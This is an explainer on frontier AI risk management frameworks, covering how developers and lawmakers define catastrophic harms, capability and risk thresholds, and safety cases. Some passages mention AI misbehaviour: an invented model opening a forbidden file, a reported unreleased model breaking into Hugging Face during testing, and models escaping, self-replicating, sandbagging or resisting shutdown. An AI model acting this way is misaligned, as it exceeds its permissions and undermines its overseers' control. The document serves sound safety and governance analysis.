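# Frontier AI risk management frameworks: cyber misuse, manipulation and loss of control

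## What a frontier AI risk framework is

A frontier AI risk management framework is a published set of rules for identifying, testing for and limiting the severe harms that the most capable AI models could cause. An AI developer or a public body writes one to settle in advance which harms it covers, which test results would be a warning, and which protections must be in place before anyone uses or releases a model. Companies use different names for these documents (responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework), and "framework" can refer to any of them.

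A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Familiar examples are the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that was at the frontier two years ago usually no longer is. Definitions use different criteria. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a model with Google's other models, while lawmakers tend to set a threshold for the computing power used in training.

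Developers need special rules for frontier models because they cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. They train it on large amounts of text and code, then test it to find out. Useful and dangerous abilities also tend to develop together. For example, a model that is good at medical research may also be good at helping someone make a pathogen.

### From proposal to legal duty

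The founding text is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. "Scaling" means making models more capable than any before them. METR proposed that each developer state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. METR thought a good policy would name the warning signs, the protections needed, the tests that would catch the signs in time, the developer's response if protections fell behind (including a pause), and some way for outsiders to check that the developer was keeping its word.

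METR illustrated the idea with biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would have to ensure that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it could not keep users from getting this help, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security had improved.

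Part of the appeal was that people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature could both accept a conditional rule, because development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR conceded that the science of testing was very new and that tests might miss real dangers or raise constant false alarms. If only the careful companies slowed down, the careless ones would take the lead, so METR allowed for an exception. A developer might continue if others' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, provided it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and it edited the post a month later to make that clearer, after some readers worried that people would mistake such policies for a substitute for regulation.

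Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement Anthropic issued the same year, highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later retrospective by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, says one aim was to create "forcing functions", meaning that a company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would feel some urgency about building them.

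OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write frameworks, and four more joined them later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

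By then lawmakers had taken up the idea. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, though the developer still chooses much of what it contains. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice take on similar duties. In May 2026, OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. Anthropic (2026) still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

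### Basic concepts

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often it does it when it can. Testers measure capability by trying as hard as they can to get the model to perform a task, and propensity by watching what it does in a realistic situation. When a criminal uses a model, the criminal supplies the harmful intent, so the risk depends mostly on the model's capability. Propensity matters more when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. Google may therefore accept a model with some ability to evade oversight if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make that ability dangerous.

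Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. It depends partly on the person. For example, a phone app that identifies wild mushrooms gives a beginner a lot of uplift but a mycologist hardly any. Uplift also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Google uses a world without generative AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Both keep the baseline fixed, which makes sense because if a developer compared each model with the previous one, every increase could look small while the total grew large.

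Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. For example, a bottle of painkillers in a house with a toddler carries an inherent risk. A child-resistant cap and a high shelf reduce it, though not to zero, and the parents have to decide whether to accept the residual risk.

Misuse is harm caused by a person who uses a model for a harmful purpose. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. A simple example of a similar problem is a navigation app that sends a lorry down a footpath because it is the shortest route. The app follows its instructions but produces a result nobody wanted. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its first policy, it distinguished deliberate misuse from destruction caused by models that act against their designers' intent. The same ability can contribute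 to both risks. METR worried about models that can copy themselves between computers and acquire resources. A hostile state might release such a model on purpose, or the model might, in principle, escape on its own.

### The steps from risk to decision

Most developers follow roughly the same sequence, though no two frameworks are identical. They identify risks, work out how each harm could happen, test the model, apply safeguards, judge what risk remains, decide how to proceed, and report. METR found considerable overlap among the twelve policies it compared. All twelve companies described safeguards for models in use. Nine set capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger required safeguards once a model has them. Seven said they would test in a way that draws out the model's full ability.

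Developers begin by listing risks, drawing on their own research, outside experts and, increasingly, the law. They keep only harms above a certain size. OpenAI lists cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google's list is similar but groups misalignment with the risks of AI that speeds up AI research.

The name of a risk is too vague to test, so the developer next describes how the harm could come about, which is called threat modelling. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) breaks each scenario down into the model's operating environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. Testers then know what to look for. Google sets each of its main thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for the harm to occur.

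Testing then establishes the inherent risk. Google's testers give the model the tools and extra computing power that real users would probably add. They set an alert slightly below the true threshold because a model may improve before its next full assessment. Even a careful test can understate a model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to prompt or equip it, so OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on those abilities. It starts with automated tests, which can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model has it, and uses human experts and outside evaluators for harder cases. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not show that the model hadn't.

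If the inherent risk is too high, the developer applies safeguards. Some control how people use the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people ask, checking users' identities and closing accounts. Others protect the weights from theft. A developer needs both kinds, because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and run the model unmonitored.

Specialists then test the safeguards by attacking them, and the developer estimates the remaining risk. Google also considers how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other companies' models already offer. For its main thresholds, it adds a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The comparison with other companies' models is the most debatable part of this assessment. If an equally capable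 model with weak safeguards is already public, one more release may add little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one determines how much risk the others accept.

People inside the company make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group works from two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards.

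Finally, most developers publish a document with each major release, often called a "system card", that describes the tests and their results. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomed these reports but pointed out that they still depend largely on what the company tells the public about itself. After release, monitoring may turn up misuse that nobody foresaw, and a substantially improved version of the model has to go through the tests again.

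A hypothetical model, Larch, shows how the steps fit together. Its developer lists cyber attacks as a risk, and its threat model describes a small criminal gang that uses AI to shut down dozens of hospitals at once. In a sealed-off copy of a hospital network, Larch reaches the central servers in four attempts out of ten. The gang's members would almost never succeed with ordinary tools, so the uplift is large, and so is the inherent risk. During the same tests, Larch twice opens a file its instructions had forbidden. This is a sign of misalignment, a separate problem from criminal misuse, and the developer starts to measure how often it happens. The developer trains Larch to refuse attack requests, adds monitoring, moves the weights to a more secure system and reserves the strongest cyber functions for security firms it has vetted. Hired attackers get around the refusals within a week. The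 developer fixes the weakness and tests again, and this time the attackers fail. Its safety group judges the residual risk acceptable for a limited release but not a general one, the chief executive agrees, and the company publishes its results. Three months later, monitoring reveals that one of the vetted firms is selling its access, and the developer reopens the assessment.

OpenAI took a real model, Astra, through a similar process in 2026. In August it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. The usual sequence puts most checks just before release, which is too late to prevent harm during testing. This weakness became clear that summer. According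 to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while the model was still being tested. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company to revising the Preparedness Framework so that its safeguards cover training as well as deployment.

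### The main documents

Six documents come up again and again in the study of these risks:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) is the company's own policy, with "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.
- OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) is its answer to Californian and European law, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks it covers.
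- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) has the most clearly separated steps, from identifying a risk to accepting what remains of it.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the company frameworks, and the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) (version 3.4, in force since July), centres on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports.
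- The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, 2025), by Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model may cross.
- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice concerns "systemic risks", which METR's template for companies that follow the code, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), explains as risks of harm on a large scale that a developer could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and security, to their basic rights or to society as a whole.

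## Which harms the frameworks cover

The use of AI can cause many harms that no frontier framework covers, such as wrong tax advice and plagiarised homework. Companies handle most of these with ordinary product rules. Frameworks cover only harms that pass some test of seriousness, and developers and lawmakers have chosen different tests.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI set out the most explicit test in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It makes a capability a "tracked category", which it measures at each major release and prepares safeguards for in advance, only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

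- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
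- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Because the last criterion uses "or", a fast-acting poison meets it even if doctors have an antidote, but a slow-acting poison meets it only if they don't.

Capabilities that do not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories can become "research categories", for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no thresholds yet. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI split up model autonomy, which had been a single category. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category because a sudden acceleration in AI progress seemed plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It made long-range autonomy a research category, along with a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, because their threat models were not yet mature. It removed persuasion because it decided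 that the risk did not fit the criteria.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

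The harm must be large enough, and the model must also have done one of three things in the incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal plans and directs with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The list does not include manipulation of public opinion.

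OpenAI uses similar figures in its Frontier Governance Framework. It gives the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses as one example of a systemic risk, so smaller or different harms could also qualify. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be well above the Governance Framework's figure but far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. It also says in the Preparedness Framework that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

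### The European definition

The European Union has no such number. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models, takes its definition of systemic risk from the EU's AI Act. The definition has three essential elements:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
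- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it and their customers.

The Code covers harm to rights and to society as well as physical harm. It also lists features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic but are not required, including how fast the harm occurs and how hard it is to reverse. A slow and reversible harm can therefore qualify under the Code, whereas OpenAI requires a harm to be either immediate or irreparable.

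Every company that signs the Code must assess CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stressed that companies must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests looking in areas such as economic security, public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

### The lists side by side

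The table compares the EU's mandatory categories with two company frameworks and the seven areas that Shanghai AI Lab tested in 2025.

| Source | CBRN weapons | Cyber misuse | Manipulation | Loss of control | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Code of Practice | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Any further systemic risks the company identifies |
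| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | CBRN | Cyber | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Machine learning research and misalignment | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Tracked: biological and chemical. Research: nuclear and radiological | Tracked: cybersecurity | None | Tracked: AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards | None |
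| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Biological and chemical | Cyber offence | Persuasion and manipulation | Strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication | Collusion between AI agents |

All the frameworks list cyber misuse under nearly the same name. Loss of control has many names, partly because the lists mix outcomes with abilities. The EU names an outcome, which is people losing the power to direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI names abilities that could lead to that outcome, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

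METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025. Eleven mentioned cyberattacks or malware, and eleven mentioned biological or chemical weapons. Only Naver and xAI used the term "loss of control", but six others listed a closely related risk, such as misalignment, advanced autonomy or automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation.

Companies have also changed their minds about manipulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. The two companies had different ideas of what a framework is for, since models had not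 changed enough in five months to explain the difference. In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in the Governance Framework but not in the Preparedness Framework.

Chinese frameworks have covered manipulation throughout. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, assesses only five areas, one of which is persuasion and manipulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion to the newer version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which has red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The companion covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It adopts the same red lines but leaves loss of control out of its analysis of how open release changes the risks, because Tse, Galeev and colleagues found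 no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Which harms a framework covers therefore depends on the comparison it makes, as well as on how bad the harm would be.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to defraud a thousand firms, one after another, and each loses slightly more than $1 million. The losses total over $1 billion, but California's definition probably excludes them because no single incident comes close to that sum. The law does not define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that the whole campaign was one. The lawyer would also have to show that the model carried out the thefts with no meaningful human oversight, which would be hard if the gang chose the victims and collected the money.

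An earlier draft of the law would have fit these harms better. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis of the July draft, gave a definition that covered losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". This would plainly have included one gang's campaign, but not fraud by a thousand unrelated swindlers. The draft also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. Legislators later removed both provisions. The committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), described a series of changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One change instead broadened the bill by lowering the number of victims required from more than 100 to more than 50.

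Under OpenAI's five criteria, the swindles fail on severity, because $1 billion is less than one per cent of "hundreds of billions". They could pass the net-new test, which takes scale and cost into account, because a small gang's ability to deceive a thousand firms cheaply may be new, even though fraud is not. In Europe, the test is whether the swindles require a frontier model, regardless of the number of incidents. If an old, free model could write the same emails, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It may be if the gang needs a model that can research each firm and impersonate its suppliers for weeks.

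Suppose that, over ten years, AI-written posts persuade more and more people that their country's elections are rigged. California's definition excludes this case because nobody dies, no property is damaged, and the harm doesn't come from a single incident. The case also fails OpenAI's severity test, which covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage. It is less clear whether it meets the fifth criterion, since the harm is slow but lost trust may be very hard to restore.

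The EU's category of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations, and the Code mentions damage to democratic processes. A foreign government's campaign would fit. The category might not cover a decline in trust that nobody planned and that happened because voters knew any video might be fake, since that decline would not be "strategic". A company would have to consider it under its broader duty to look for other risks. Google also includes manipulation, but its threshold concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of interactions with it. Voters who read a campaign's posts on social media never interact with the model, so Google's threshold may not cover the campaign.

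In the third case, a person asks a model which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The answer is on the bottles and on many websites. California's lawmakers explicitly excluded risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. OpenAI's net-new criterion also excludes this case, because a search engine gave the same answer in 2021.

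The case is harder if the model does more than repeat a warning, for example by gathering a hundred scattered public facts, correcting the errors in them and turning them into a new plan that a beginner can follow. OpenAI's criterion can cover this case because it depends on whether the same attacker could have achieved the same result before, not on whether the information existed. California's exemption probably would not apply, since a hundred scattered pages are not "substantially similar" to a finished plan.

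### Short lists and long ones

The argument for a short list is that crossing a threshold may require a company to delay a product, restrict its users or stop development. A company that applied these measures to every harm would soon look for ways around its own rules. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance, and OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar. Companies have had trouble with even the short list. CSET cited a 2025 review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

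A short list is also easier to enforce. Companies promise to act when a model crosses a threshold, but nobody can tell when that happens if the ability can't be measured.

The main objection is that slow and scattered harms are left without a safeguard that could stop a release. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over OpenAI's 2025 changes, with some praising the clearer categories and others raising concerns. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would address persuasion risks by other means, including limits on political campaigning with its tools and investigations of influence operations. These measures can be useful, and for some campaigns they may work better than a test before release, since investigators can see what people do with a model. But investigations begin after the model is in use, and limits on political campaigning do not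 establish when a model is too persuasive to release.

Leaving a harm out because it is hard to measure can also be a mistake. If a company need not track a risk until it has a good test, it has less reason to develop one. OpenAI's research categories partly address this, because the company commits to developing tests for them, but it did not put persuasion there either. Under the EU's Code, a company must first accept harmful manipulation as a risk and then define measurable levels for it, and the Code calls for precaution where the science is incomplete. This does not guarantee a good test. For example, OpenAI's Governance Framework describes three levels for each of the other mandatory risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI still calls exploratory.

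The Code's examples of further risks include risks to the environment and animal welfare, and a company that studied them all equally would have less time to study cyberattacks. The experts who led the drafting limited the burden by writing the chapter on the assumption that only about five to fifteen companies would have to follow it, and by urging the Commission to apply it only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

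Slowness is the weakest reason for leaving a harm out of a framework, because a slow harm gives people more time to respond only if someone is measuring it. Google recognises that manipulation would probably do its damage more slowly than the other risks in its framework, and that society has ways to defend itself. It treats this as a reason to avoid very costly security for the model's weights, but still keeps manipulation in the framework.

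## How thresholds and release decisions work

Once a developer has chosen which harms to cover, it needs a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. It can base the rule on the harm itself or on what the model can do.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which a developer or regulator does not accept the risk, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws unaided.

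Many older industries use risk thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators do not accept a plant that exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and they regard a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

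Capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI developers' frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers use them mainly because they can measure a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate risk. Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, especially for rare and very large harms. It also requires information that is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

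A model's abilities are an imperfect measure of its risk, because the same model is more dangerous if more people want to misuse it or if their targets have weak defences. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and focused less on how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Thresholds in different categories may also permit very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing, because skill in biology and skill in hacking have no common unit, while the harm from each can be measured in deaths or dollars.

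Koessler and colleagues recommended using both risk and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capability would push the risk past that limit, and use that capability as the threshold in everyday decisions. Stating the limit before testing makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk, so someone outside the company would have to check its estimates.

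The published frameworks only partly specify what size and probability of harm would be acceptable. OpenAI states how large a severe harm is, but not what probability of one it would accept. Google's misuse thresholds refer to additional "expected harm" on a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, but the framework gives no figure for either.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

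OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each tracked category. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model can give someone with only basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without human intervention.

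A model's level determines when protections must be in place. A High model needs security controls during development and, if the danger is misuse, safeguards before outside release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet worked out which protections would be adequate for a Critical model, and it committed to halting further development until it had. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in 2026, to Astra for cyber.

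Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. It also considers how good the tests were, so it doesn't decide on scores alone.

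If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. To address malicious users, staff might argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. A High rating therefore does not stop a release by itself, but OpenAI must present more evidence first.

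### Google's Tracked and Critical Capability Levels

Google defines two kinds of capability level by the severity of harm that a model without safeguards could contribute to. The harm could be severe at a Critical Capability Level, and significant but not severe at a Tracked Capability Level. Google introduced Tracked levels in version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026, and has set them for CBRN weapons and misalignment but not for cyber or manipulation.

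The assessment has four steps:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations". These are tests built around its threat scenarios, and they measure how close the model is to each level.
2. Google compares the results with the "alert threshold" just below each Critical level.
3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan. This usually means applying safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.
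4. If the model has reached a Tracked or Critical level, Google tests its safeguards and estimates the residual risk. For a Critical level it also writes a safety case. An internal governance body must accept the result before outside release.

When Google updates a model, it checks whether the new version has meaningful new abilities. It runs another full assessment only if the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided the governance body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a capability level.

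Moving an alert threshold is sensible if the test turned out to be too easy. A company could also move one to avoid delay, and outsiders could tell which reason applied only if the company published its reasoning. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective judgement.

### Yellow and red lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applies a method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that starts from the outcome and works back to the model. Each red line is an unacceptable outcome, and each yellow line is based on a concrete scenario that could lead to one. Analysts draw the lines by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together.

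For cyber offence, the environment might be a criminal's anonymous servers or a network of more than fifty computers in different places. The threat source might be a gang that wants to attack more victims at lower cost, or a state that wants to enter one well-defended system. The capabilities include security knowledge, coding, reasoning and tool use. For one set of tests, the lab assumed an attacker with some knowledge who wanted help exploiting known flaws, so it gave each model a test computer with standard hacking tools and internet access.

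The results place a model in a zone. Developers may release a green-zone model routinely and monitor it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk. In July 2025, the lab placed every model it tested in the green or yellow zone. In August 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold" on Concordia AI's risk monitor.

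For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues added a fourth dimension, societal resilience. They also argued that developers should set lower thresholds of concern for these models, because once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, restrict access or withdraw the model. The same ability is therefore more likely to lead to unchecked misuse. OpenAI and Google consider the type of release mainly when they choose safeguards, after rating the model.

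### A worked example

In this invented example, a hundred criminal groups each make two attempts a year to shut down a large company's computers. One per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. A new model would triple the success rate, and the developer's safeguards would stop 90% of the added harm.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Average yearly cost |
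|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 200 | 1% | 2 | $100 million |
| With the model, no safeguards | 200 | 3% | 6 | $300 million |
| With the model and safeguards | 200 | 1.2% | 2.4 | $120 million |

The model's inherent risk is the extra $200 million a year, and its residual risk is $20 million. The developer could release the model under a risk threshold of $50 million a year but not under one of $10 million.

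The developer probably knows the cost of a successful attack better than the other inputs, because companies have suffered such attacks before. It knows much less about the number of attempts, because criminals do not report their failures and a helpful model may attract new groups. If the number of attempts doubled, the residual risk would rise from $20 million to $50 million. The tripling is also uncertain, since that estimate would come from automated tests or from volunteers who may not behave like real criminals.

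The 90% figure is at least as doubtful, because it depends on attackers who have not yet tried to get past the safeguards. If someone published a way around the model's refusals and the safeguards stopped only half the added harm, the residual risk would be $100 million. If the number of attempted attacks also doubled, it would be $250 million, more than twelve times the original estimate.

Even an accurate average can be misleading. A residual risk of $20 million a year could mean one extra $50 million attack every two and a half years, or a 2% chance each year of a single $1 billion attack and no extra harm otherwise. The second possibility carries about a 10% chance of a billion-dollar attack within five years, which might close hospitals across a country at once.

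Regulators in other industries often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI risk threshold could likewise limit both the average loss and the chance of a billion-dollar loss.

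### Allowing for uncertainty

Developers rarely attempt such a calculation in public. They allow for uncertainty mainly in how they interpret their tests.

When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI has done with some models. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The developer can rule that ability out if the model cannot answer basic laboratory questions. Correct answers to all of them are much weaker evidence, because the model may still be poor at guiding a real person. A laboratory study could help settle the matter but might take months, and under this rule the developer applies the safeguards in the meantime.

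The rule leads to restrictions on some harmless models. It also changes what a rating means, since a model may be rated High because the tests were too easy to show that it belonged in a lower category. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab likewise could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need more detailed threat modelling to make any further claim.

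Developers can also treat test results as a lower bound on ability. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best software tools available. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further, as an attacker could. Even these tests can underestimate what the model can do later. For example, a model might solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks in March, and the same model might solve 60% in June with a new tool. A decision that relied on the first figure may then be wrong. A company can add safeguards later to a model it hosts, but it has to allow for such improvements before it releases weights.

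A safety margin is the gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level at which it expects danger. Google's alert thresholds are an example. The faster models improve, the larger the margin needs to be. If scores can rise by five points a month and full assessments are three months apart, the alert threshold should be at least fifteen points below the danger level. Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress makes the margin too small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that developers differ in how often they test and how large their margins are, so the same result could trigger action at one company and not at another.

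### Safety cases

The safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

Researchers at GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, adapted the method to hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an "inability" argument, which holds that a model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. It begins with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this down into smaller claims that evidence can support:

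1. The developer separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for new kinds the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer describes scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. It concentrates on the easiest ones, such as a technical non-expert looking for software flaws in essential infrastructure.
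3. It turns each scenario into tasks. These are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.
4. It shows that the model could not raise the non-expert's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity, and that the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best work.

The second step assumes that a model that cannot help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a model that is useless to a beginner might still save an expert weeks of work.

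Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. A company might choose tasks that its model does badly. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of scenarios could be incomplete. A hostile state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers never had. Listing these problems lets a reviewer challenge a particular claim instead of a general assurance that the model is safe.

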